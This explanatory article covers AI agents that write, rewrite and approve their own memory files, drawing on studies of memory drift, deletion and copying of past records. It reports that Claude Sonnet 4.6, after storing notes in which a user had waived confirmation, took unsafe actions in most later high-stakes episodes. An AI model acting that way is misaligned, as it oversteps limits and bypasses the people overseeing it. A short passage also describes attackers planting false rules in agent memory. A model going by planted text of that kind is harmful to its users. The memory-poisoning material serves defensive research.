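# AI agents that rewrite their own memory and approve their own changes

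## How an AI agent writes, rewrites and approves its own memory

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model reads an instruction, chooses an action such as sending an email or running a command, reads the result and chooses again. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Agents of Chaos*, distinguishing a system that can plan and act over several rounds from a chat assistant that only describes what one might do.

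An agent's memory is whatever it stores outside its model weights and reads again in later tasks. A person can write this memory by hand, but several widely used agents now write it themselves. They record what happened, draw general lessons from those records, rewrite old lessons as new experience comes in, and judge whether each change is sound. This may let an agent get better at its work without anyone retraining a model or editing a file. But a mistaken lesson also affects later work, and the same system that drew the lesson reviews it.

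### Fixed weights, changing text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Training is slow and expensive, and a developer normally serves one finished set of weights to many customers, so an agent's weights don't change between conversations. The model doesn't retain a finished conversation in any other form either. In Claude Code, a coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text a model can read at one time, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

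An agent carries information from one task to the next as text. Before a task, its software copies some of the stored notes into the context window beside the user's request. The model's output depends on everything in the window, so changing one line can change what the agent does without changing the model's weights. An agent whose notes include "this client pays in euros" will probably write the invoice in euros. Without that line, the model has to guess the currency. Guesses and checked facts look alike in the window unless the software labels them.

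*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a model's weights as internal memory, and text records and searchable databases as external memory. The cycle of writing, rewriting and approving described here changes only external memory.

### Trajectories, abstractions and rules of conduct

The simplest thing for an agent to store is a trajectory, the raw record of what it saw, did and obtained during one task. Trajectories are long and much of what they contain matters only once, so many agents also store abstractions, which are rules, summaries or skills that they infer from trajectories. Consolidation means rewriting trajectories or older entries as abstractions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that this compression requires judging which details mattered and when the pattern holds. A rule that worked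 in one task may have depended on something that the next task lacks.

Agents also read files that set out who they are and how they should behave. A person usually writes the first version, rather than the agent drawing it from experience, but the agent may have permission to edit the files.

OpenClaw keeps all of this in separate files, which makes it a convenient case to follow. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and reach through chat applications. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, describe it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with more than 220,000 installations. Its memory files are in Markdown, plain text with light formatting. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* give the main files these roles:

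| File | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The record of each conversation | The software | When a search turns them up |
| memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md | Daily notes: observations and running context | The agent, during work | Mostly when a search turns them up |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | A nightly consolidation; the agent | At the start of a session |
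| USER.md | The user's preferences, as instructions | A nightly consolidation; the agent | At the start of a session |
| skills/ | Procedures for recurring jobs | The user or the agent | In later sessions that need them |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | The user and the agent | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | The user; accounts differ on the agent | Every session |
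| DREAMS.md | A summary of the nightly changes | The nightly consolidation | Never as memory; it is for human readers |

The transcripts are trajectories, while MEMORY.md and the skills contain mostly abstractions. The daily notes are in between, because the agent has chosen what was worth writing down.

OpenClaw gives conflicting guidance on who may edit AGENTS.md, the file that holds the agent's instructions. It lists the file as "Human only", but in the starter text for the same file it tells the agent to update AGENTS.md, or the relevant skill, when it has learned a lesson. In the corresponding text for the persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, OpenClaw describes the file as "yours to evolve" and asks the agent to tell the user about any change. In the installation that Shapira and colleagues tested for two weeks in early 2026, the agents could modify all of their workspace and memory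 files, including their operating instructions. The software placed the instruction and persona files in the model's context on every turn.

### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints, and the agent's memory includes a rule to give refunds only within thirty days of purchase. A customer complains about a broken kettle on the forty-fifth day, and the agent grants a refund anyway. Its software records the conversation, the refund and the five-star rating that follows. The agent infers from this record and two similar ones that "refunds please customers", and proposes adding that line to its memory. It then compares the line with the three records, finds that they agree, and approves its own proposal. The software stores the line. When the next complaint arrives, a search retrieves the line and puts it in the context window, where it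 influences what the agent does next.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou write the update of the stored abstractions in a form that simplifies to

S(k+1) = U(S(k), A(k); M(k+1))

The index k counts tasks. S(k) is the set of abstractions stored when task k begins, and A(k) is the set of new candidates the agent infers from its records. M(k+1) is the collection of trajectories and their outcomes, including those of task k. The update procedure U takes S(k) and A(k) and returns S(k+1), the set stored for the next task. The semicolon separates the two sets U works on from the evidence it may use, M(k+1). If the kettle is the sixtieth task, S(60) contains the two original rules, A(60) contains "refunds please customers", M(61) contains sixty records, and S(61) contains three rules.

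The equation has no separate symbol for approval, which happens inside U. The notation puts almost no limits on what U does. U may filter the candidates, prune old entries or merge the two, but it may also append every candidate without reading it. The equation doesn't require U to examine M(k+1).

If the agent does look at the records, it will find support only for the narrow claim that good ratings followed refunds. The records do not show that the shop owed the money, because the rating measures only whether the customer was pleased. They also do not show how customers would have rated a repair or a patient explanation of the policy, because the agent never offered these customers either one. The wording of the lesson also encourages the agent to treat a side effect as a goal.

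More records of the same kind may not help. A task's trajectory depends on the model's weights, the task, and the context that the software retrieves from both M(k) and S(k). Once the refund rule is in S, it influences the conversations that enter M. The agent grants more refunds and collects more five-star ratings, which appear to support the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou trace how a stored rule influences a trajectory, which produces records that the agent later retrieves and uses to form a new candidate rule. The evidence available to U therefore comes partly from the abstractions under review.

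### How independent a check can be

Self-validation occurs when a system approves a memory change it proposed itself, with no evidence from outside its own beliefs. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the memory or judgement being tested. Most real reviews fall somewhere between the two, as the kettle case shows.

The weakest review takes place in the same conversation. The model has just generated an argument for the refund and the lesson to be stored, and both texts are still in its context window when the software prompts it to judge whether the lesson is sound. A fresh context removes that source of error, because it contains only the proposed line, the existing memory and perhaps a few transcripts. Both procedures are still self-validation. The model has the same weights in either context, so a tendency to treat customer satisfaction as success will probably persist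 in the review.

A different model has different weights, and it might flag that satisfied customers are not the shop's only concern. Whether this amounts to an outside check depends mainly on what the second model can read. If it receives the agent's summary of transcripts the agent chose, its verdict rests on the material in question. Developers also train their models on overlapping text, so two models may well share an assumption. A second model's review is a borderline case, closer to an outside check when the model can obtain evidence that the agent did not select.

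A test against the world uses information that the memory did not produce. The shop could compare the refunds with its written policy and its accounts. It could also respond to late complaints with either a refund or an explanation, chosen at random, then compare the ratings and costs. These are outside checks as long as the agent neither sets the correct answers nor chooses which results count.

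The star rating comes from a real customer rather than from the agent's own beliefs, so it is proper evidence about what pleases customers, but it has almost no bearing on whether to grant refunds. An agent can therefore have outside evidence for one claim and approve a related claim on its own authority.

Human review can also depend on the agent's own summary. A manager who knows the refund policy and reads the transcript provides an outside check, but one who reads only "lesson: refunds please customers, supported by three cases" and clicks to accept is still relying on the agent's version of events. A second model with access to the shop's accounts may therefore be a more independent reviewer than a person with a one-line summary.

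### An agent's own mistakes and an attacker's text

An attacker can also put false content into an agent's memory. Wang, Tu and colleagues studied this in a live OpenClaw installation. The attacker first gets a false fact, rule or skill into the stored files, and an ordinary request in a later session then triggers the harmful action. Like the refund lesson, the false content affects later behaviour because the software loads the files again.

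The two problems have different sources, which affects the remedy. Someone writes planted text to cause harm, and it often arrives through a web page or a stranger's message, so software can reject it based on its source. The agent inferred the refund lesson from accurate records of real customers, but the inference was wrong. The subject here is this second kind of error, which an agent makes from its own work while following its normal process.

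### What products do in late 2026

OpenClaw's nightly consolidation, which its developers call dreaming, is on by default and runs at 3 a.m. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, fixed code first ranks the candidate entries by six weighted signals: how well an entry matched past searches (0.30), how many signs of use it has accumulated (0.24), how many different queries brought it up (0.15), how recent it is (0.15), how strongly it recurred over several days (0.10) and how densely it is packed with concepts (0.06). A candidate must also reach a minimum score, number of recalls and number of different queries. Most of these signals measure use and none measures truth, so a wrong entry about something that comes up every week could do well on nearly all of them.

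A language model receives the surviving candidates and the current MEMORY.md in a fresh context. It decides which entries to add, merge or retire, and code then carries out the decisions. The code checks the form of the file, rejecting a rewrite that would lose more than a quarter of the earlier entries, omit a source reference or exceed the size limit. The model has no tools during this step, so it cannot run a program, query a database or open a web page to check whether an entry is correct. In an example from OpenClaw's developers, three sessions run into the same build problem, and dreaming then promotes the workaround. The score does not account for whether the workaround removes the fault or only hides it.

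OpenClaw is much stricter about origin. Its code labels each entry as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system's instructions, and it excludes the last two groups before any candidate reaches the model. OpenClaw would probably exclude the refund lesson if the agent had drawn it from customers' messages, because customers do not own the agent. But a mistaken inference from the owner's conversations is labelled "agent" and remains eligible, so the check offers limited protection against the agent's mistakes.

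Learned skills come closest to plain self-approval. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the agent repairs a learned skill that misled it, and saves a new procedure after difficult work, within the same turn. A background review later looks for lessons that the agent missed. By default, every change takes effect immediately and can be undone. Users can instead choose a "propose" mode, in which OpenClaw stores the lessons from background review as drafts that a person applies or discards. The software does not announce the drafts, so the person has to check for them. The user can also ask the agent to read all the waiting drafts and recommend which to keep, so the agent's judgement can influence the human review. Oddly, the documented procedure is more cautious with lessons that the user requests, because the proposal from a /learn command stays pending until someone approves it.

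In Claude Code, the user writes instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and the model records build commands, debugging insights and preferences in a separate "auto memory". Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory at the start of a session. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, saves facts to memory itself when a user mentions them. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a saved entry becomes part of the model's standing instructions from the next session onward.

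Writing a rule in any of these files does not enforce it. Anthropic describes both kinds of Claude Code memory as context rather than enforced configuration, and directs users who need to block an action to a separate mechanism that runs before the agent uses a tool. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* likewise says that memory can record that an action needs approval but cannot enforce the requirement.

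OpenClaw, Claude Code, Hermes and OpenAI's coding agent Codex all keep memory in Markdown files on the user's machine, so users can inspect much of it. OpenClaw can also import the other three agents' files. An OpenClaw user can edit the memory files in a settings page, track their history in the version-control system Git, and read in DREAMS.md how many entries the last consolidation added, merged or retired, with short extracts of the changes. OpenClaw saves the previous MEMORY.md before each accepted rewrite. It also records which sessions many entries came from, so that a user can remove what the agent derived from a given session, although OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that this does not erase everything the agent has seen or written. By default, users can review new text only after it is already in use.

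## How repeated rewriting makes a memory less accurate

Consolidation shortens text, so it has to leave something out. Suppose an agent's nightly rewrite merges the shop's thirty-day refund rule from the kettle example with other rules about complaints into "offer a refund when the product is faulty". The new line covers more cases but omits the time limit. The agent could restore the limit in a later rewrite if it also read the shop's written policy, but the new line alone gives no sign that a limit existed.

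A short calculation shows how such losses add up. Let p be the probability that a condition survives one rewrite, and suppose that each rewrite works only from the version before it. The probability that the condition survives n rewrites is then

P(n) = pⁿ

If a condition has probability p = 0.97 of surviving each rewrite, the risk from any single rewrite is small, but the condition has only about an even chance of surviving 23 rewrites and about a 0.22 chance of surviving 50. An agent that consolidates its memory every night reaches 50 rewrites in about seven weeks. A rule with several conditions is more likely to lose one. If the losses are independent, a rule with five conditions has the same 0.22 chance of keeping them all through ten rewrites.

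The figure of 0.97 is an illustration, and the formula assumes that a lost condition is never restored. Suppose the model also reads the original records at each rewrite and restores a missing condition with probability r. The long-run probability that the condition is present is then r / (r + 1 − p), or about 0.77 with p = 0.97 and r = 0.10. The loss compounds mainly because the model has no access to the original records in later rewrites, or doesn't use them.

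Measured losses can be much larger than 3% a round. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tracked how repeated rewriting changed the recorded timing of events and their status as planned, uncertain or complete. With the open-weight model Gemma, 8.4% of timings and 15.8% of statuses had drifted when the model first extracted them, rising to 69.7% and 78.1% by the fourth round. With Qwen, also open-weight, the figures rose from 7.0% and 12.0% to 91.1% and 92.6%. Liu and Zhao present these as descriptive trends and do not claim to have isolated the cause.

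Sometimes a correction never reaches the stored memory. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the memory tools mem0 and LangMem recorded that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator and now handled software releases. Her promotion was reversed in less than a day, but both tools recorded the reversal only when it appeared in the same session as the promotion. Otherwise, they kept the outdated claim as fact.

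### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the model correct solutions to learn from, so mistaken records could not explain a bad memory. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle combined one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring.

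One experiment used 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. In one condition, GPT-5.4 went through the set repeatedly and updated its stored lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution in view. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. In the other condition, it consolidated the whole set in a single update and solved 18. The model and the prompts were the same in both conditions.

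The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but the body gives 46%. An accuracy of 52.6% means a failure rate of 47.4%, which supports the figure in the body. The abstract probably mislabels an accuracy of 54% as the failure rate.

The difference between one-pass and streamed consolidation became smaller when Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. One-pass consolidation no longer stayed at 100% but averaged 70.0%, while streamed consolidation averaged 55.8%, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. Part of the fall from 100% may be a selection effect, since a model does not always reliably solve a puzzle that it has solved once.

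A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better baseline. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% on these without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. It solved all 33 in at least one run without memory, but only 22 after the first pass and 20 after the tenth. Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that were solvable without memory, which inflates the no-memory figures. That choice cannot explain the fall of almost 17 points between the first pass and the tenth, because GPT-5.4 was using consolidated memory both times.

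The researchers also tested whether long prompts caused the loss of accuracy. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy with the damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instructions had the model treat each stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples, so the model used the memory better, but the memory's contents stayed damaged.

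### Agents in charge of their own memory

In these experiments the researchers fixed when GPT-5.4 had to consolidate. A capable agent might do better if it could decide what to revise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting OpenCode, a coding agent that can run on different models, freely inspect, edit and delete its memory. Each model had its largest reasoning budget and worked on the same 50 test problems.

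| Model | No memory | Best score reached | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher than it did without memory, although according to the paper's caption every model fell to or below its no-memory score.

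The declines may be overstated, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one even if nothing has deteriorated. GPT-5.5's peak was only one problem above its starting score, and repeated runs of the main puzzle experiment typically varied by several points. The 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance than the falls of 10 and 12 points for the other two models.

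In a wider comparison of seven published memory systems, including LangMem, mem0 and Letta, every system's score fell from its peak in at least one combination of model and task. The size of the drop depended heavily on the system and the task, ranging from zero for LangMem on simulated shopping with Claude Sonnet 5 to 50 points for a system called ACE on tasks in simulated phone and web applications.

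### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to wrong grouping, lost conditions of use, and overfitting to a narrow stream of experience.

Wrong grouping happens when an agent draws one lesson from tasks that need different methods. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through a set of 19 puzzles, covering all six types, ten times and ended with a single stored strategy: treat the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. A new puzzle only required removing every object of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids with a few lines of code. With the memory, it looked for a frame, produced empty grids and solved none. GPT-5.4 was able to tell the types apart, because it eventually stored examples of every type when it could keep raw examples, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. An agent that has to write a lesson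 after each small batch must do so before it has seen that many examples.

The loss of conditions is clearest in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4 wrote a starting memory, and the smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote it 200 times. After 20 rewrites, the memory held 42 fairly specific entries, one of which was that cooling an object takes fewer steps than heating it. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 entries were instructions to always light the target with a desk lamp. That advice suits tasks that involve examining something under a lamp, which made up 8 of the 48 tests, but the entries no longer limited it to those tasks. A third model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the starting memory, 22 with the final one and 19 with none.

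A check on the size of the file can miss this kind of erosion. In a related run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single step, and the models that used the memory then solved between 6 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks. OpenClaw's limit on how many entries a rewrite may lose would have stopped that step. It would probably have allowed the changes to the lamp advice, because the number of entries changed little while their content got worse.

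A count of past support can also be misleading. ExpeL, another memory method, gives each stored rule a number of votes. One rule began with 28 votes as advice on using one object to examine another. By the 200th rewrite, it had 99 votes and recommended actions that advance the current subgoal, which is too general to help with any task. The software had kept the votes each time the model replaced the text, so about 80 of them were for earlier versions of the rule.

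The opposite fault is overfitting, where a lesson is too specific. Zhang and colleagues gave a model puzzles of a single type over many rounds of consolidation. It kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its memory had come to describe those particular puzzles instead of the method for solving them. ACE stored a similarly narrow rule for ALFWorld tasks in which the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere. The rule describes putting a mug in a cabinet, but the tasks also involve other objects and places such as shelves and countertops.

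### Rewriting, adding and keeping the record

These faults could arise when a model first writes a lesson or when it later edits one. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could do to its memory after each puzzle.

| What GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Keep no memory | 38.6% |
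| Rewrite existing lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with correct code | 76.6% |

After 400 steps, in-place rewriting had left the memory barely more useful than no memory at all. Forbidding edits but allowing deletions raised accuracy by about 21 points, so removing whole entries did much less harm than rewording them. Hiding the old lessons from the model while it wrote a new one raised accuracy by 20 points over the version that showed them. This suggests that a mistaken lesson also affects the next one, even when the model doesn't edit the old text.

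Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but the two effects differ by only one point, which is too little to rank them, and the three conditions without rewriting have no error estimates. It is also uncertain how much is lost when a lesson is first written. Raw records scored 76.6% when they contained the solutions as code, but 70.4% when they were in ordinary language, almost the same as the best append-only memory. The gap between the raw records with code and that memory may therefore be due more to the usefulness of code than to compression.

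Hiding old lessons from the model is impractical because it can't avoid repeating lessons it can't see. When GPT-5.4 updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of every one, the version with hidden lessons accumulated nearly five times as many entries as the visible version and outgrew the context window before step 400. When consolidation was compulsory, it also scored lower at the two earlier checkpoints. Old lessons help the model see where new material belongs, and updating less often gives errors in those lessons fewer chances to spread. Larger batches also helped ordinary rewriting, where accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update and 43.2% with one.

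Raw records also did well outside the puzzles. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with a log of past tasks in its context, averaged over four repeats. With each of three systems that distil lessons, it completed between 57.1% and 75.3%. The log was not wholly raw, since it held a summary of each task, but the model did not merge the summaries. On the simulated applications, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's lessons, scoring 74% compared with at most 70% with any version of the log.

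It is less clear whether an agent can be trusted to choose between keeping raw records and consolidating them. Zhang and colleagues report that agents given this choice kept mostly raw records and generally outperformed agents that had to consolidate every time. In ten repeated runs, though, the result depended on how many puzzles each update covered. The agents with a choice scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% to 43.2%) but lower with eight (39.8% to 47.8%).

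### What consolidation is still good for

An agent can't keep adding records to its context window forever. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) says that raw histories take up space in proportion to their length and are practical only when small. The agent can instead search for a few records at a time, but the search has to find the right ones, and a general pattern may be visible only across many records.

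A model with every fact in view can still answer wrongly, because some of the facts are out of date. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tested models on long conversations in which facts and decisions changed. With the conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer 14.9% of the time. With a structured list of the current facts, it did so 36.3% of the time. When the software behind the list consolidates facts, it keeps each replaced entry for later inspection but withholds it from the model when the model answers.

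Memory also helped at first in most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, and some systems stop rewriting it while it is still helping. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot and could replace its whole working memory, up to 32 kilobytes of text, after every practice attempt. Its success rate on 510 test scenes rose from 46.7% to 81.7%. The number of rewrites was limited because the model had at most 15 attempts per task and the memory stayed fixed during the test. Each task also had its own memory, which left little opportunity to mix up unrelated tasks, and the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded. These conditions may explain why replacing the entire text, the most drastic kind of rewriting, did not cause the harm seen in the puzzle results.

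*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) more directly challenges the claim that repeated rewriting makes a memory less accurate. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 updated a text memory over ten simulated nights of conversation. At the end, it answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly and was no less accurate on older facts than on recent ones. When the memory instead held only the latest part of the raw transcript, cut to the same size, the agent answered 14% correctly. That comparison understates how well raw records can work, because a searchable archive would have kept the earlier days. The lack of decline with age is stronger evidence, but it comes from three conversation histories and concerns facts about users, which are easier to copy intact than a skill.

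The method of updating may explain part of this result. Claude Opus 5.5 returned edits that added, updated or merged particular entries, so any entry it did not touch stayed word for word the same. In the formula above, n counts the rewrites of one entry, and for many facts n may have been zero. OpenClaw's nightly consolidation also works entry by entry, so the lines it merges often should erode most.

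Rewriting can improve a lesson when new evidence arrives. In an ALFWorld run described in *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent searched for an apple and a potato, found neither and ran out of moves. After finding such objects in later tasks, the agent revised its memory to attribute the early failures to the number of moves searching takes. In the same run, advice about a desk lamp survived repeated consolidation and gained support from several kinds of object, while the details of individual tasks faded. Both cases show what consolidation is meant to achieve, though they were selected from a single run.

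Even careful rewriting depends on the quality of the records. Zou also altered 40% of the conversation turns before each nightly update. When the alterations were passages from *Moby-Dick*, the model identified them as out of place and recall did not fall. When they were plausible wrong details, recall fell to 60%, and the model often stored the wrong detail even though another turn contained the right one. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that bias in an agent's experience persists even through perfect consolidation. Wang and colleagues show in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how records shaped by an agent's own mistakes can make a deleted lesson reappear.

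## How a false lesson survives and returns after deletion

Suppose the shop's owner finds "refunds please customers" in the agent's memory a month after the kettle complaint and deletes it. By then the agent has answered forty late complaints with that line in its context. It granted refunds for nearly all of them, received mostly five-star ratings and inferred a further lesson, "offer the refund before the customer asks". Deleting the first lesson leaves the second in memory. The forty transcripts also still show refunds followed by good ratings, so at the next consolidation the agent can infer the deleted lesson again, this time from forty cases instead of three.

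In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues distinguish error propagation from error reproduction. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty entry and acts on it again, and deleting the entry stops this direct reuse. In error reproduction, the error returns in a new abstraction, which the agent infers from trajectories that the old error shaped. This can still happen after deletion because the agent doesn't need to see the old rule to infer a similar one.

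### What a deletion leaves behind

With S and M standing for the stored abstractions and the trajectories as before, let D be the abstractions in S that descend from the false rule. One rule descends from another if the agent inferred it, directly or through intermediate rules, from trajectories made while the other rule was in its context. If the owner deletes a set of entries R and changes nothing else, then

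S′ = S − R,  D′ = D − R,  M′ = M

where the primes mark what remains. If R contains only the original rule, D′ equals D, so every descendant is still in memory. The owner can delete the descendants as well, but M stays the same whichever abstractions go.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a deleted message can survive in entries derived from it. The researchers gave a memory system an invented private code, had it build a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, returned the code in about two thirds of cases, but never in control runs that had not included the original message. This result is hardly surprising, because the summary repeated the messages word for word. In a harder version, only the parts of the code remained, in separate records, with a public rule for joining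 them. Three small models still rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes.

Recovery fell to zero when the software also removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message. This remedy requires a complete record of sources, which the experimenters had because they built the memory themselves. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that systems that consolidate memories into lossy summaries have already destroyed the records needed to trace what to delete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends checking copies, summaries and derived rules separately after removing their source.

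A false rule is harder to remove than a private code because some of its influence is in accurate records. The refund transcripts describe real conversations and contain facts about faulty kettles that the shop needs. Wang and colleagues note that an agent could exclude from later synthesis every record made while a suspect rule was in context. This would prevent those records from turning the old rule into a new one, but it could also exclude a lot of useful information. If OpenClaw's MEMORY.md contained a false line, for instance, the agent would have to exclude the records of every session since the day it wrote that line.

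### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Old transcripts do more harm because agents copy them as well as using them as evidence. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. They called this tendency experience-following.

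The three agents wrote code to query medical records, planned short driving paths and classified network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Each started with a small memory and either kept it fixed or added finished tasks to it under one of three policies. The coarse check used a language model's verdict, which for the medical agent was its own signal that it had finished. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer by comparing the output with the correct answer.

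| What entered memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that passed the coarse check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new record was worse than storing none, though only slightly for network attacks. With the coarse check, the medical agent was nearly twice as accurate as with the fixed memory, so even a model's assessment of its own work can be a useful filter. The driving agent, however, did worse with model-approved records than with no new records.

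To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. When the agent stored everything or used the coarse check, the performance gap between the ordinary and corrected versions widened over time. Under the strict check the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary version outperformed the corrected one. This is good evidence that mistakes in records compound, because only the content of the examples differed. The agents stored no abstractions, though, so the experiment tested propagation but not reproduction.

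Later work has found similar copying in newer systems and clarified when it does harm. In an example from *STRATA* (2026), an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. It followed the procedure verbatim and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solved. The procedure may have been correct for the task where the agent learned it. Links that brought up a warning about the opposite goal raised the overall ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) lists conflicting advice, accidental correlations in past trajectories and poorly matched retrieval among the causes of such failures researchers have since identified.

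Labelling a record as a failure may not stop an agent from copying it either. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models that had seen a tool call fail, along with its error message, repeated the call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the message beside it. The test covered repetition within a single transcript, and larger models may be less prone to it.

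Raw transcripts can influence stronger models too. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took notes during routine clean-up jobs, sometimes after a user had asked them to stop requesting confirmation. With those notes in memory, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of later high-stakes episodes, up from under 1%. In one group of 47 scenarios, models received either the notes or the transcripts behind them. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either, and two Opus models did slightly worse with the transcripts than with the notes, so deleting only the notes would have done little to prevent unsafe actions in those scenarios.

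### Evidence the agent never collects

A false rule can also survive because it stops the agent from trying the action that would disprove it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents had blocks to move, a memory of text files and no assigned task. One agent recorded that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead, although placing does work. That agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group, even though it knew how to produce extra blocks.

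Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the belief from both the log of past events and the file of general knowledge, so the agent had no stored account from which to infer it again. They then compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Deleting only the general rule might have had a weaker effect.

Another agent had recorded as fact that a rock on the island could not be placed. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded and used the rock to reach the island's highest point. Nothing in its memory had prompted the retest. If it had followed its note, it would have gained no evidence that the note was wrong.

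This kind of entrenchment depends on what a rule forbids. An agent that wrongly believes an action works will keep taking it and may see it fail, but an agent that wrongly believes an action is useless will avoid it, so its later trajectories will contain no counterexample. Under the refund rule, the agent keeps testing whether refunds please customers but stops testing explanations.

Agents sometimes correct themselves without prompting. One agent on the island reviewed its record of fifty juggling cycles, noticed that they were too quick to be real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Its timings were detailed enough to contradict its claim, but the refund transcripts provide no such check on a conversation that never took place.

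### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design in which the agent never stores its lessons. The agent keeps trajectories and outcomes, writes guidance for the current task when it seems useful, and discards it afterwards, so the set S stays empty.

Before each task the agent chooses among four ways of using its records. It can read up to five of them directly, extract action patterns from successes, draw a broader plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. To choose, the software finds up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option m as

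score(m) = r(m) + 0.5 × √(ln N / n(m))

Here N is the number of similar tasks found, and n(m) is how many of them used option m. The term r(m) is the average reward of those attempts, with more weight on similar and recent ones. A success adds 1 to the reward, and an extra model call to write guidance subtracts 0.05. The square root favours options with few trials, so that one bad result does not rule an option out permanently.

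In a constructed example from the paper, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. One of its records shows a failed attempt to heat a tomato that the agent had not picked up. The agent writes a warning not to heat anything it isn't holding, completes the task and discards the warning. But the trajectory of the successful attempt, which the warning influenced, stays in M. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still return this way, so the design removes only the direct reuse of stored guidance.

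They tested it on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a simulated shop called WebShop, with three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds. The table gives average success after the tenth round. The averages for single models and the overall figure without memory were calculated here from the published scores.

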